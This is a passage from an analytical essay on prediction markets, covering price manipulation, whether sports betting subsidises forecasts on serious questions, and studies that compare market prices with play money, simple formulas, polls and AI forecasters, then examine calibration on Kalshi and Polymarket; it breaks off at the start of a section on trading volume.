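Some people trade to move the price. For example, a campaign might buy contracts on its own candidate to make her look likely to win. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds such a trader to a version of Kyle's model. The manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know exactly.

If everyone expects the manipulator to push the price up by 5 cents, the market makers allow for it, and the push has no effect on average. They can't allow for trading they fail to predict, which acts as extra noise. That noise makes informed trading more profitable and gives people more reason to become informed. In the model, greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can therefore make prices more accurate on average. Hanson goes further in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias,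 and says that rich manipulators with a legislative agenda would be good for markets on climate change.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), however, simulated an election market in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* and found that a "whale", a very rich bettor with a biased view, could shift the price for a while. The other bettors had limited budgets, received noisy signals about public opinion, and differed in how quickly they changed their minds. The larger the whale's share of the money in the market, the more he shifted the price. The distortion was also larger and lasted longer when other bettors learned slowly or followed the price instead of their own information.

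These results are compatible. Hanson and Oprea's result depends on traders doing more research in response to mispricing, which can't happen in the simulation because each bettor's expertise is fixed at the start. Informed traders also need to know that manipulation is likely, and they need time and money to act on it. A market that stays open for a year gives them a better chance to do so than one that closes in an hour.

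It can also be hard to tell a manipulator from an expert. In 2024, Polymarket identified a French trader who had bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Trump won, so the trader may have been an expert.

Manipulation gives little support to the argument that important markets need sport. Few people would pay to change the odds on an ordinary game, since hardly anyone acts on them. People have much more reason to distort a price that voters or legislators read. If Hanson and Oprea are right, important markets therefore attract some of their own traders who lose money to better-informed ones.

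### From football to inflation

The cross-subsidy claim holds only if gamblers' losses on one subject improve forecasts on another, and nothing in Kyle's model produces that effect. In the model, the profit from knowing about inflation depends on the noise trading in the inflation contract. If football fans double their betting, they double the profit from understanding football but don't change the profit from understanding inflation.

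The sports market can benefit the inflation market only through something the two share. The simplest example is software. An exchange needs a system for matching orders, a phone app and a way of checking customers' identities, and once revenue from sport has paid for these, it can list an inflation contract very cheaply. In the Cato Institute podcast, Hanson compares this to hot dogs and ham sandwiches. People who buy hot dogs help to lower the price of bread, which makes ham sandwiches cheaper, so a sandwich eater shouldn't resent them. But cheap listing only gets a contract onto the exchange and doesn't give anybody a reason to research it.

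Market makers who come for sports might also trade in other markets. A trading firm that has connected its systems to Kalshi for football can quote prices on inflation at little extra cost. But it will be wary if most people who want to trade inflation know more than it does. In Kyle's model, λ rises as noise trading falls, so a given order moves the price further. In practice, the firm would offer only a few contracts or leave a wide gap between its buying and selling prices. It might offer more contracts or narrow the gap if the exchange paid it to.

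Customers are a more promising channel. A football fan with $30 left in his account may bet on the next inflation figure because that market is there. His bet adds noise to a market that needs it, and the table suggests that the first few such bettors can matter a great deal. Kyle's model supports this version of the claim best, but the effect depends on sports fans also betting on other markets, and according to Schwarz they have not done so consistently.

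The exchange could also use its sports fees to fund markets that don't cover their costs. One economist, writing in Econlib, hopes that revenue from sport will support a wider range of valuable markets. But an exchange doesn't have to use the money this way, and one that wants to maximise profit will subsidise an inflation market only if it expects something in return, such as new customers, publicity or goodwill from regulators.

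The last shared resource is legal permission. Hanson lists legal precedents among the benefits of the current boom, along with lower infrastructure costs and customers who are used to the product. A ruling that federal law protects sports contracts would presumably protect inflation contracts too. Kalshi listed COVID and election contracts before it offered any on sport, so the consequential markets did not originally need sport to become legal. Their legal status may now depend on it, however, and the same Econlib economist worries that the backlash against sports betting could also shut down the most informative markets.

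Sports markets also compete with serious ones for people and money. Suppose a trading firm has one spare statistician, who could make $5,000 from an inflation contract or $4,000 from football, so she works on inflation. If the noise in football doubles, football is worth $8,000 and she switches. The inflation price then gets worse even though the exchange is busier. Traders also can't stake the same capital on two contracts at once, and the exchange's engineers can't work on better questions about epidemics while they are building a new kind of parlay.

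Gamblers' tastes can affect which questions exchanges offer, even on serious subjects. In Asterisk, Schwarz describes Kalshi's weekly markets on which company has the best AI model. They settle within days, which suits bettors but is too soon to help a firm choose a supplier. They also rely on a ranking based on users' votes, which he says AI experts don't consider credible. Such a market could attract enough noise traders and sharp analysts to make its forecast accurate, but the forecast would still have little use.

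### Paying for a forecast directly

Someone who wants a forecast of inflation could instead pay for it, without waiting for gamblers to take an interest. Hanson designed a way to do this, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a formula replaces the human market maker. A sponsor puts up money, and the software is then always willing to trade. If it has sold *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, the price of a Yes contract is

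*e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)).

The price starts at 50 cents, before the software has sold anything, and rises as people buy Yes. The sponsor chooses the number *b*. A larger *b* lets people trade more before the price moves far, but it also increases the sponsor's maximum loss. On a yes/no question, that maximum is *b* × ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *b* is $10,000, it is about $6,931. The loss approaches this limit if traders push the price almost all the way to the correct answer.

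Suppose a trader does some research and correctly concludes that the event has a 60% chance of happening. To move the price from 50% to 60%, she buys 4,055 Yes contracts for $2,231, an average of 55 cents each. They pay $4,055 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so they are worth 0.6 × $4,055 = $2,433 on average. Her expected profit is about $200.

That might be enough to get a hobbyist to spend an evening on the question, but not to get a professional to spend a day on it, and the trader also has a 40% chance of losing her $2,231. The reward depends heavily on how wrong the starting price was. She would expect to make only about $8 by correcting the price if the right probability were 52%, but about $3,680 if it were 90%. The scheme therefore pays most for large corrections and very little for small ones, which is sensible because a two-point correction would rarely change a decision.

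A sponsor must risk much more money to attract professional research. With *b* at $1 million, a trader who corrects the price from 50% to 60% can expect to make about $20,000, and the sponsor could lose $693,000. Whitaker and Mazlish think that large trading firms would want profits in the millions. To offer an expected profit of $1 million on the same correction, the sponsor would have to risk about $34 million.

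The sponsor is likely to lose less than these worst-case amounts. On average the sponsor loses only what the traders gain, which in the $10,000 example is the same $200. If nobody learns anything and the price stays at 50%, the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor's money also rewards research on the question the sponsor cares about, whereas a gambler's losses reward research on whatever he bet on.

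It is less clear who would sponsor such markets. Prices are hard to keep secret, so most people who benefit from a forecast can avoid paying for it. Whitaker and Mazlish add that a market has to reward a whole crowd, while a company can hire one good team of forecasters and also get their reasoning. Hanson, by contrast, argues that demand for better decisions is much larger than demand for fun or hedging, but that institutions are slow to adopt anything that threatens the people in charge. Almost nobody subsidises these markets today, which fits both explanations. A government could pay where the benefit is widely shared. Whitaker and Mazlish mention a proposal for a subsidised market on total spending in the economy, which might help a central bank set policy.

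The exchanges could easily afford it. At $1.75 per 100 contracts, the highest fee AIBM found in one Kalshi market, fees on about 400,000 contracts would cover the sponsor's worst-case loss of $6,931. Industry-wide volume in October 2026 was equivalent to more than 120 billion contracts. Fees from sports markets could therefore fund thousands of small subsidised markets if an exchange chose to use them that way. Hanania similarly suggests that Polymarket put some of its profits into a heavily subsidised forecasting contest with real money and academic prestige attached.

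Cheaper research would also reduce the need for subsidies and gamblers. In the calculation behind the table, the number of informed traders depends on the noise divided by the cost of research, so making research ten times cheaper improves the price as much as multiplying the noise by ten. Schwarz, who now runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, reports in Asterisk that the company entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024 and that they outperformed most of the human traders, using models that are now badly out of date. If AI can research an obscure question for a few dollars, a $200 reward may be enough.

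## Controlled tests that use sport to compare forecasting methods

Play money, polls, simple formulas and AI could all replace some of what a real-money market does. Researchers have tested each of them on sport.

These tests need many events because luck hides most differences in skill. Suppose that in evenly matched games, one method always gives the right probability and another is always 5 percentage points off. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The better method's score will be lower by 0.05², or 0.0025, on average. But in any single game, luck moves the difference by about 0.05, twenty times as much, so it takes about 1,600 games for the better method to stand out clearly. Major League Baseball plays 2,430 games in one regular season, while US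 presidential elections are held only once every four years.

### Real money against play money

In *Does Money Matter?* (2004), Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues compared two exchanges during the 2003 season of the National Football League (NFL), the top American football league. TradeSports, based in Ireland, took real money. NewsFutures gave its members free play money, and those who had the most could use it to bid for a few monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For each of 208 games, the researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on game day.

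Prices on both sites closely matched how often the favourites won. Favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 cents and won 65.9% of their games, while those on NewsFutures averaged 65.6 cents and won 66.8%. The Brier scores were almost identical, at about 0.219 for real money and 0.218 for play money. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest against 1,947 people who gave probabilities for the same games. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th, the real-money prices 12th, and the average of the contestants' forecasts 39th.

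The two sites tied over 208 games, but they may not have been equally accurate. Their prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, and it would take a few thousand games to tell which site was more accurate. A gap that small matters to hardly anyone except bettors, so the play-money forecast was good enough for most purposes.

The researchers suggest that two effects of real money cancelled out. It gives people more reason to do research, but it also gives more weight to the opinions of rich people, who may have inherited their money or earned it through an unrelated skill. On NewsFutures, the main way to get rich was to forecast well, and some members had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had a commercial interest in this result, though the data came from public prices and a contest with fixed scoring rules.

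A more serious problem is that NewsFutures members could look up real-money odds on the same games. The researchers argue that the differences between the two sites' prices show that they weren't both simply copying bookmakers. That is probably right, but the prices had a correlation of 0.97, and play-money traders could have started from the bookmakers' odds and adjusted them slightly. The experiment therefore shows that a play-money market can be accurate when real-money betting on the same event already exists, but not how accurate it would be if nobody bet real money on football.

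### Markets, bookmakers and tipsters

*Sports forecasting* (Spann and Skiera, 2009) compared a prediction market with betting odds and published tipsters, using up to 837 games from three seasons of Germany's top football league. The market correctly predicted a home win, draw or away win in 52.7% of games, and the odds in 52.9%, a difference of two games. Always picking the home team would have been right in 50.4% of games.

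The tipsters made picks for 678 of these games and were right 42.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for always picking the home team, 53.7% for the odds and 54.3% for the market. The market is therefore a big improvement on a newspaper column but barely improves on a bookmaker's odds.

Combining the methods made the forecasts more accurate. In the 380 games where the market, odds and tipsters all agreed, they were right 57.1% of the time. Many of those games presumably had clear favourites, so some of this gain comes from skipping the hard ones. Spann and Skiera also found that a bettor could not have made money by following the market, because the German state bookmaker charged a 25% fee. Without a fee, the market's picks would have returned 12.3%, but backing the home team every time would have returned 11.8%, so little of that profit depended on the market.

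Other experiments with football markets have been less consistent. *On the Forecast Accuracy of Sports Prediction Markets* describes one in which the markets beat random guessing and another in which they barely did. Bookmakers also did better relative to the markets in the second experiment than in the first. The researchers who ran the second experiment couldn't find a single factor that explained when the markets succeeded.

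### A formula with three numbers

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, had much more data, including more than 7,000 NFL games and nearly 20,000 baseball games. They compared betting markets with polls and with a formula simple enough to work out by hand. For the NFL, the formula gives the home team's chance of winning as

0.58 + (home team's record − away team's record)/2,

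where 0.58 is how often home teams win in general, and a team's record is the share it won of its last 16 games. If the home team won 10 of its last 16 and the visitors won 6, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2, or about 70%. It ignores injuries, the weather and everything else about the game.

The researchers then compared how well each method predicted the final margin between the teams. The table's third column compares each method's improvement over the crudest forecast with the markets' improvement. The comparison is approximate because the methods' data cover different years.

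| Method | Typical error, in points | Share of the markets' improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | None |
| Formula with team records | 13.7 | About two-thirds |
| Average of entries in an online contest | 13.4 | About nine-tenths |
| Betting markets | 13.3 | All |

Goel and colleagues emphasise that the markets were only 3% more accurate than the formula. That figure understates the markets' advantage in skill, because most of the error comes from luck, which no method can remove. The formula achieved only about two-thirds of the markets' improvement. But luck also affects the results of decisions based on a forecast, so a forecast that is typically off by 13.3 points is hardly more useful than one off by 13.7, unless the decision is a bet.

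The formula is better evidence against the need for a market than the play-money result, because it doesn't use anybody's odds, whereas the contest entrants may have looked at the odds before forecasting. Goel and colleagues also tried a cruder poll, which paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 3 cents per forecast. They asked 100 people a week for 15 weeks and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. The results were nearly as accurate as the formula's, though the stated probabilities were typically about 10 percentage points away from how often the teams won. With so few games, even a good forecaster could show a gap of that size.

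The researchers looked separately at NFL games between a winning team and a losing one, to address the objection that the league's limit on player spending keeps games close and makes all methods look alike. In these games, the two markets' typical errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the formula's was 13.5. In baseball, where analysts have far more statistics, the formula again nearly matched the betting market.

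The same researchers also compared forecasts of opening-weekend revenue for 97 films. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market on film revenues, was off by about 65% on average, compared with about 69% for a model that used only the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches for the film. Films aren't designed to be close contests, so the small gap between markets and simple models in sport isn't simply a result of how leagues organise their games.

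### Attempts to move the price

A forecast is less useful if people can easily distort it. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the economist Colin Camerer tested whether people could distort the odds at racetracks, where a horse's odds depend on its share of all the money bet. A large bet shortens the odds at once. Other bettors may then back the horse because they think somebody knows something, or avoid it because it now pays less.

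Camerer placed $500 bets on horses and later cancelled them, so they cost him nothing. He compared each horse with a similar one he hadn't bet on. His bets visibly moved the odds and seemed to draw a little extra money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and could easily have been chance. Camerer's 1996 working paper reports the same result for $1,000 bets at a smaller track. He thinks some bettors followed the money and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

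This shows that other bettors didn't amplify a false signal, but a determined manipulator might still succeed, because leaving his money in place would change the odds directly.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, studied manipulation in a laboratory, where they knew the asset's true value and could choose who had a reason to distort its price. They gave some traders an incentive to push the price up. Those traders made higher offers, but the others compensated by changing the prices at which they would trade, and the market price was about as accurate as it was without manipulators. This result matches one part of Hanson and Oprea's later theory, that traders offset manipulation they expect.

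Neither experiment included anyone like the trader who bet $45 million on Trump in 2024. Tests on election markets are closer to that case, though still much smaller. In the Iowa market on the 2000 US election, researchers made random investments worth about 2% of all trading. Prices moved at first but soon returned to near their earlier levels. Other researchers have manipulated election markets, so the good results at the racetrack don't guarantee that a political price is safe from manipulation.

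### AI forecasters and the market price

AI is now the most serious rival to the market price, but it is difficult to test fairly because a model can copy the price. *The copier line*, a 2026 forum post about the AI forecasting test ForecastBench, mentions a model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Such a model could score well, but its score would not show that forecasters can do without the market.

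In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared forecasts from four AI models with market prices. Starting in mid-September 2026, they saved web search results every two days for 150 questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, removing any item that showed the question's own market price. Once they knew the outcomes of 144 questions, they gave the models the saved results in chronological order. All four models were less accurate than the market, whose opening prices had a Brier score of 0.215. That was only modestly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored.

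The models may have lost partly because of the information they were given. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where a model was far behind the market, public information it missed explained nearly three times as much of the gap as information it misread. The models also couldn't run their own searches, so the test probably underestimates how well AI can forecast.

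Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, let AI systems search for themselves but limited them to material published before 1 July 2026 and blocked prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that had a Polymarket price, the leading systems matched the market and the best three scored slightly better, though with so few questions that small lead could easily be luck. Without search, every model did worse than the market. The questions were mostly consequential, and sport was only one of nine subjects, so the results are relevant to the forecasts that people might use.

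AI forecasts can improve on market prices when combined with them, even if the forecasts are less accurate on their own. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reports this result for an earlier system, AIA Forecaster, in busy markets. The paper also criticises tests that mix sport, politics and economics into a single score, which can hide where a model does well. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), for example, models scored between 0.18 and 0.22 on Kalshi questions, compared with 0.187 for the market. But 76% of those questions were about sport, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would forecast a war or a bank failure.

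The best recent test on sport alone used the 2026 men's football World Cup. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI systems for the chances of a win, draw or loss in all 104 matches. They scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome an equal chance would score 0.667. Bookmakers' odds scored 0.469 and the best AI system scored 0.471.

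That tiny gap doesn't mean that AI could replace the betting market, because the systems' forecasts closely followed the odds, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, while Gemini mentioned them in only 12% and had the worst Brier score of the four, 0.483. 104 matches are too few to reliably separate forecasters this close together, but the pattern is what one would expect if the AI systems were getting much of their accuracy from the odds.

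*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI systems with a bookmaker and an exchange. The best system picked the right result in 70.7% of matches. The most popular picks among a group of football fans were right in 69.7%, the bookmaker BetVictor's in 68.3%, and Polymarket's in 65.4%. Here too the differences amount to only a few matches, and the forecasts weren't all made at the same time or for exactly the same matches. The results therefore give no reason to think that the exchange's prices were better or worse than the fans' guesses.

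Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, report separate scores for sport and other subjects but don't compare them with market prices. They asked six models, all now old, about 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search the web. Sport was the worst subject for three of the four Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.195 on sport and 0.126 on weather, where lower is better. Part of that difference may come from the questions, since a game between well-matched teams is hard for anyone to predict.

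These results weaken the argument that society needs gamblers to get good forecasts. Someone with an important question can now get an AI forecast that is often nearly as accurate as a busy market's price, including on questions that nobody trades. But where a good price exists, it may still improve the AI's forecast. The World Cup results also don't show how well AI would forecast sport without odds to read.

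### From games to elections and epidemics

Sport is easier to forecast with any of these methods than many questions that matter more. The NFL formula works because each team has a recent record and the rules rarely change. No similar record exists for a new virus or the first election after a revolution. In such cases, a market might have a bigger advantage over a formula because it can use the judgement of people who understand the new situation. Or it might do badly because few people understand the situation and even fewer want to trade.

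Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that simple methods had also done well in politics. Statistically corrected polls and a model based on voters' views of a single issue had both beaten the Iowa market at predicting election winners. For the 2024 US presidential election, however, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that all five sets of market prices it examined had better average daily Brier scores than all three poll-based forecasting models. Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, while the best model scored about 0.241.

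All those daily scores depend on one result. The markets had given Trump a better chance than the models had, and he won. If Harris had won, the ranking would have reversed. Across 56 state and district contracts the gap was much smaller, with Polymarket at 0.040, Kalshi at 0.041 and the best model at 0.046. These contracts aren't 56 independent tests either, because a national swing affects many states at once. Sport avoids this problem, but it can't show which method will work best in the next election.

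Markets may also react faster to news, which comparisons of pre-game forecasts don't measure. When Colin Powell scheduled a press conference about the 1996 Republican nomination, his price in the Iowa market collapsed within minutes because traders guessed he was about to withdraw. A weekly poll would have missed this. Goel and colleagues suspect that most decisions don't need such quick updates, and that well-designed polls and models could often react almost as fast.

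There is therefore a good case for using sport to test forecasting methods, but the tests don't require today's volume of betting. An average of only $7,530 changed hands on each TradeSports contract in the NFL experiment, and the World Cup researchers gave their AI systems imaginary money. Researchers can also keep using sportsbook odds, as several of these studies did.

It is harder to say whether large stakes would help on an obscure but important question. Football fans will spend hours forecasting games for play money because they enjoy it, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues warn that this interest may have helped their play-money market do well. A market on bank regulation couldn't rely on that enthusiasm, so play money might not be enough.

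## Accuracy in the exchanges' own records

Tests of forecasting methods on sport usually cover a few hundred events. The exchanges have records of hundreds of millions of trades, mostly on questions that now have answers, so researchers can check the prices against the outcomes and compare sport with other subjects.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A price is well calibrated if it matches how often such events happen. To check this, a researcher groups contracts by price and counts how many paid out. In this invented example, the exchange does well but not perfectly:

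| Price | Contracts | Paid out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| 30 cents | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 50 cents | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| 70 cents | 100 | 71 | 71% |
| 90 cents | 200 | 186 | 93% |

Contracts priced in the middle of the range paid out about as often as their prices implied. The 10-cent contracts paid out less often than that, and the 90-cent contracts more often. A gap of 3 percentage points could easily be luck in a group of 200 contracts, but not in a group of 20,000.

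Suppose a Lakers win is priced at 90 cents, an interest rate cut at 60 cents and rain at 20 cents, and only the Lakers win happens. The squared gaps between price and outcome are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04, and the Brier score is their average, about 0.137.

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Home teams in the NFL win about 58% of their games, so someone who gives every home team a 58% chance will be well calibrated but can't tell which home teams are likely to lose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

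What they lack is resolution, which is high when events with high prices happen much more often than events with low prices. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who distinguished a forecast's quality from its value, also showed how the parts fit together:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall, and is 0.25 if half of them do. Suppose half the games are priced at 80 cents and half at 20 cents, and both prices are well calibrated. Each group's results are then 30 points from the overall average of 50%, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

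### The favourite-longshot bias

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) checked Kalshi's prices from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, leaving out any with less than $1,000 of trading, and recorded each day's last price for up to ten days before the market closed.

Events with higher prices happened more often, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias and have long known it from racetracks. The straight line that best fits the data implies that a Yes contract priced at 5 cents wins about 3.4% of the time, and one priced at 95 cents about 96.5%.

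An error of 1.6 points costs the buyer of a 5-cent contract nearly a third of the price. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their price on average, after fees, while those above 50 cents made a small profit. The average return across all contracts was about −20% even before fees. This average can be negative in a zero-sum market because it gives a 5-cent contract the same weight as the 95-cent contract on the other side of the trade.

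Small errors in traders' beliefs are enough to produce this pattern. In the researchers' model, people disagree about an event's chances, and their average belief is slightly too close to 50%. The model fits the data well if people think a 15% chance is about 18%. Professionals could profit by buying the underpriced favourites, but Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the markets were too small and the returns too risky to attract enough of them. Six days before one inflation announcement in 2025, for example, only $33.60 of Yes contracts were on offer at the best price.

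*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) reports a related pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Traders bought too many Yes contracts in markets that mostly settled as No, and market makers profited from this, which helped cover their losses to better-informed traders. This is good evidence for Hanson's idea that careless bettors make informed trading possible.

The bias seems much smaller on Polymarket. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that buyers of contracts trading below 10 cents paid an average of 5.2 cents per contract and lost an average of 0.23 cents. They averaged over trades, which gives busy markets more weight, so the difference between the exchanges may be smaller than it looks.

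Parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all occur, can be worse value than the contracts they combine. If two unrelated teams each have a 50% chance of winning, a parlay on both should cost 25 cents. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) compared 12,639 parlay trades on Kalshi with the prices of the separate contracts. Parlays on two to four games were typically priced about right, but those on eight games cost 7% too much and those on ten games cost 22% too much. Parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. The 24% figure covers just 15 days, when many parlays depended on the same games, so some of the shortfall may be luck.

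The favourite-longshot bias hardly matters to a firm that will act only if the chance is above one in three. It matters more for warnings of epidemics or bank failures, which usually seem unlikely at first. A price of 5 cents might lead someone to pay for a precaution that isn't worth it if the true chance is 3%.

### Sport, politics and economics

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared subjects using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Two-thirds of the Kalshi trades were on sport. Le left out contracts with fewer than ten trades, and trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents. These are the results for four subjects on Kalshi:

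| Subject | Average gap between price and frequency | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.8 points | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| Finance and economics | 1.6 points | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 1.6 points | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Politics | 11.7 points | 0.147 | 0.119 |

Sports prices were very well calibrated, and political prices were by far the worst calibrated. Politics still had the best Brier score, because its prices differed much more between events that happened and events that didn't.

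Political prices were usually too close to 50 cents. When a political contract traded at 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time. Political prices on Polymarket showed the same pattern. Le suggests that people with strong and opposing convictions keep political prices from moving far enough from 50 cents, whereas sports traders share a steady flow of public information about scores and injuries.

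People who know about this bias can correct for it by reading a price of 75 cents as a probability of nearly 90%, but no similar correction would make a sports price more informative. The Brier scores still don't show that political traders are more skilled, because some political questions, such as which party will win a safe state, are easy. Sports leagues try to keep their games close, so even a perfect analyst would often have to forecast a probability near 50%.

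A fairer test of skill compares the market with other forecasts of the same event. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, makes this comparison for economic announcements since 2022. Kalshi lists a set of contracts on each announcement, and their prices together imply the chance of every outcome. If "above 4%" costs 40 cents and "above 4.25%" costs 22 cents, traders see an 18% chance that the interest rate will be between the two.

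The researchers took the middle of this distribution on the day of the announcement as Kalshi's forecast. They compared it with Bloomberg's survey of economists or, for the Federal Reserve's interest rate, with the futures market. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Announcement | Survey or futures | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.080 |
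| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi matched the professionals and may have beaten them on inflation, though the evidence is fairly weak. The traders may also have seen news that arrived after the economists answered the survey. Kalshi's lead on interest rates comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when its traders correctly leaned towards a half-point cut.

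Kalshi's prices were also fairly well calibrated for these announcements. Low inflation and low unemployment were slightly more common than the prices implied, possibly because traders paid extra for contracts that protected them against bad news.

A difference of 0.02 percentage points on the morning of an announcement is unlikely to change a decision. It is more useful that Kalshi's interest-rate forecasts were about as accurate as professional forecasters' even 150 days ahead, because Kalshi's prices change daily and the professionals' survey comes out every six weeks. Much of this record also predates January 2025, when Kalshi began listing sports markets, so the accuracy of its economic prices didn't depend on sports betting.

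*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, by Harry Crane and the economist Koleman Strumpf, uses trading data supplied by Kalshi to compare prediction markets with poll-based forecasting models over the last month of the 2024 campaign. The markets did better than the models in the presidential race, but that is only one result. Crane and Strumpf also scored smaller contests. In the seven battleground states, Polymarket's average Brier score was 0.167 and Kalshi's 0.182, while the best model scored 0.213 (lower is better). In 19 Senate races, both exchanges scored 0.090 and the best model 0.094.

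Crane and Strumpf also tested whether a trader could have made money on Kalshi by trusting a model. Their hypothetical trader bought one contract a day in each contest, on whichever side was too cheap according to the model. Depending on the model, the trader lost between 50 and 83 cents of every dollar staked in the battleground states, but roughly broke even on the Senate. Trump won all seven battleground states, so those results are closer to one piece of evidence for the market than to seven. The Senate result is probably a better guide to the next election.

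### How long before the result

The accuracy of a price depends heavily on when someone reads it. The table below uses Le's estimates to calculate how often an event happened when its contract traded at 70 cents on Kalshi. It leaves out a separate correction for prices that are too high or too low overall.

| Time before the market closed | Sport | Politics | Finance and economics | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
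| Under 1 hour | 72% | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 71% | 78% | 70% | 68% |
| 2 to 7 days | 71% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| 1 week to 1 month | 74% | 83% | 77% | 73% |
| Over 1 month | 81% | 81% | 73% | 76% |

Sports prices were accurate in the last week before an event, but more than a month ahead they were as badly calibrated as political prices. Few ordinary games have a busy market a month in advance, so those early prices presumably come mostly from championships and other season-long contests. A shirt manufacturer or a sponsor might be able to use these early forecasts, whereas almost nobody but bettors needs the more accurate prices from the last week.

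One explanation for the poor early prices, which Bürgi and colleagues take from earlier research, is that a contract ties up the buyer's money. Someone who pays 95 cents for a contract on a near-certain event ten months away earns 5 cents for a long wait, so buyers may offer less than the true probability. Kalshi now pays interest on some positions, which should reduce this problem.

Prices taken just before the end of an event can make an exchange look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a contract on a team costs 60 cents before the game and 99 cents with a minute left, and the team wins. The Brier score is 0.16 for the first price and 0.0001 for the second. Their average is 0.08, half the pregame score, because the second price comes from a time when anyone watching could have named the winner. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, the average error falls gradually as the closing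 date approaches and then drops steeply on the last day.

Calibration can also appear to worsen sharply just before a market closes. Moshrefi studied about 23 million trades on professional basketball, baseball and ice hockey games in spring 2026. Prices were very well calibrated between 30 minutes and four hours before the close, but in the final ten minutes they were too high for likely losers and too low for their opponents. The effect was strongest in hockey, where teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

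The favourites were too cheap in the data. This contradicts Moshrefi's suggestion that people with losing bets overpay for the other side to limit their losses, because overpaying would have made the favourites too expensive.

Some of the effect may come from the method, which sorts trades by how long before the actual end of the game they took place, a time nobody knows in advance. If a losing hockey team equalises and the game goes to overtime, trades from just before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The group of trades from the last ten minutes would then include too many games in which the comeback failed, and cheap contracts would look overpriced even if traders had judged the chances perfectly. Researchers could avoid this by sorting trades by the time left on the game clock.

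### Which contracts researchers count

Researchers can score only contracts that have settled, which can bias the results for questions that take years to settle. Suppose an exchange lists 100 contracts, each on whether a different leader will leave office within five years. Ten leave in the first year, so the exchange settles those contracts as Yes and the other 90 stay open. A researcher who scored the settled contracts at that point would find that all of them had ended in Yes, and would wrongly conclude that the prices had been far too low.

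This problem rarely affects sports markets because games finish on schedule. Even among Kalshi markets past their closing date, Le found that 98.1% of sports markets had a definite result, compared with 94.1% of political ones. The accuracy record is therefore slightly more complete for sport.

A large number of trades also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The data of Bürgi and colleagues include about four times as many contracts as events, and contracts on the same event are linked. If one candidate wins an Oscar, for example, the contracts on all the others lose. Thousands of people may also trade the same contract, which has only one outcome. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error became roughly 50 times wider, and about half of the variation in calibration turned out to be noise.

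Political prices were still poorly calibrated after this adjustment. But Le grouped only contracts on the same event, so a few national swings could still have a large effect on the political results. Sport has thousands of games whose results are mostly unrelated, so its calibration figures are more trustworthy.

### Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

The exchanges' records give little sign that volume improves accuracy once a market has a reasonable amount of trading.

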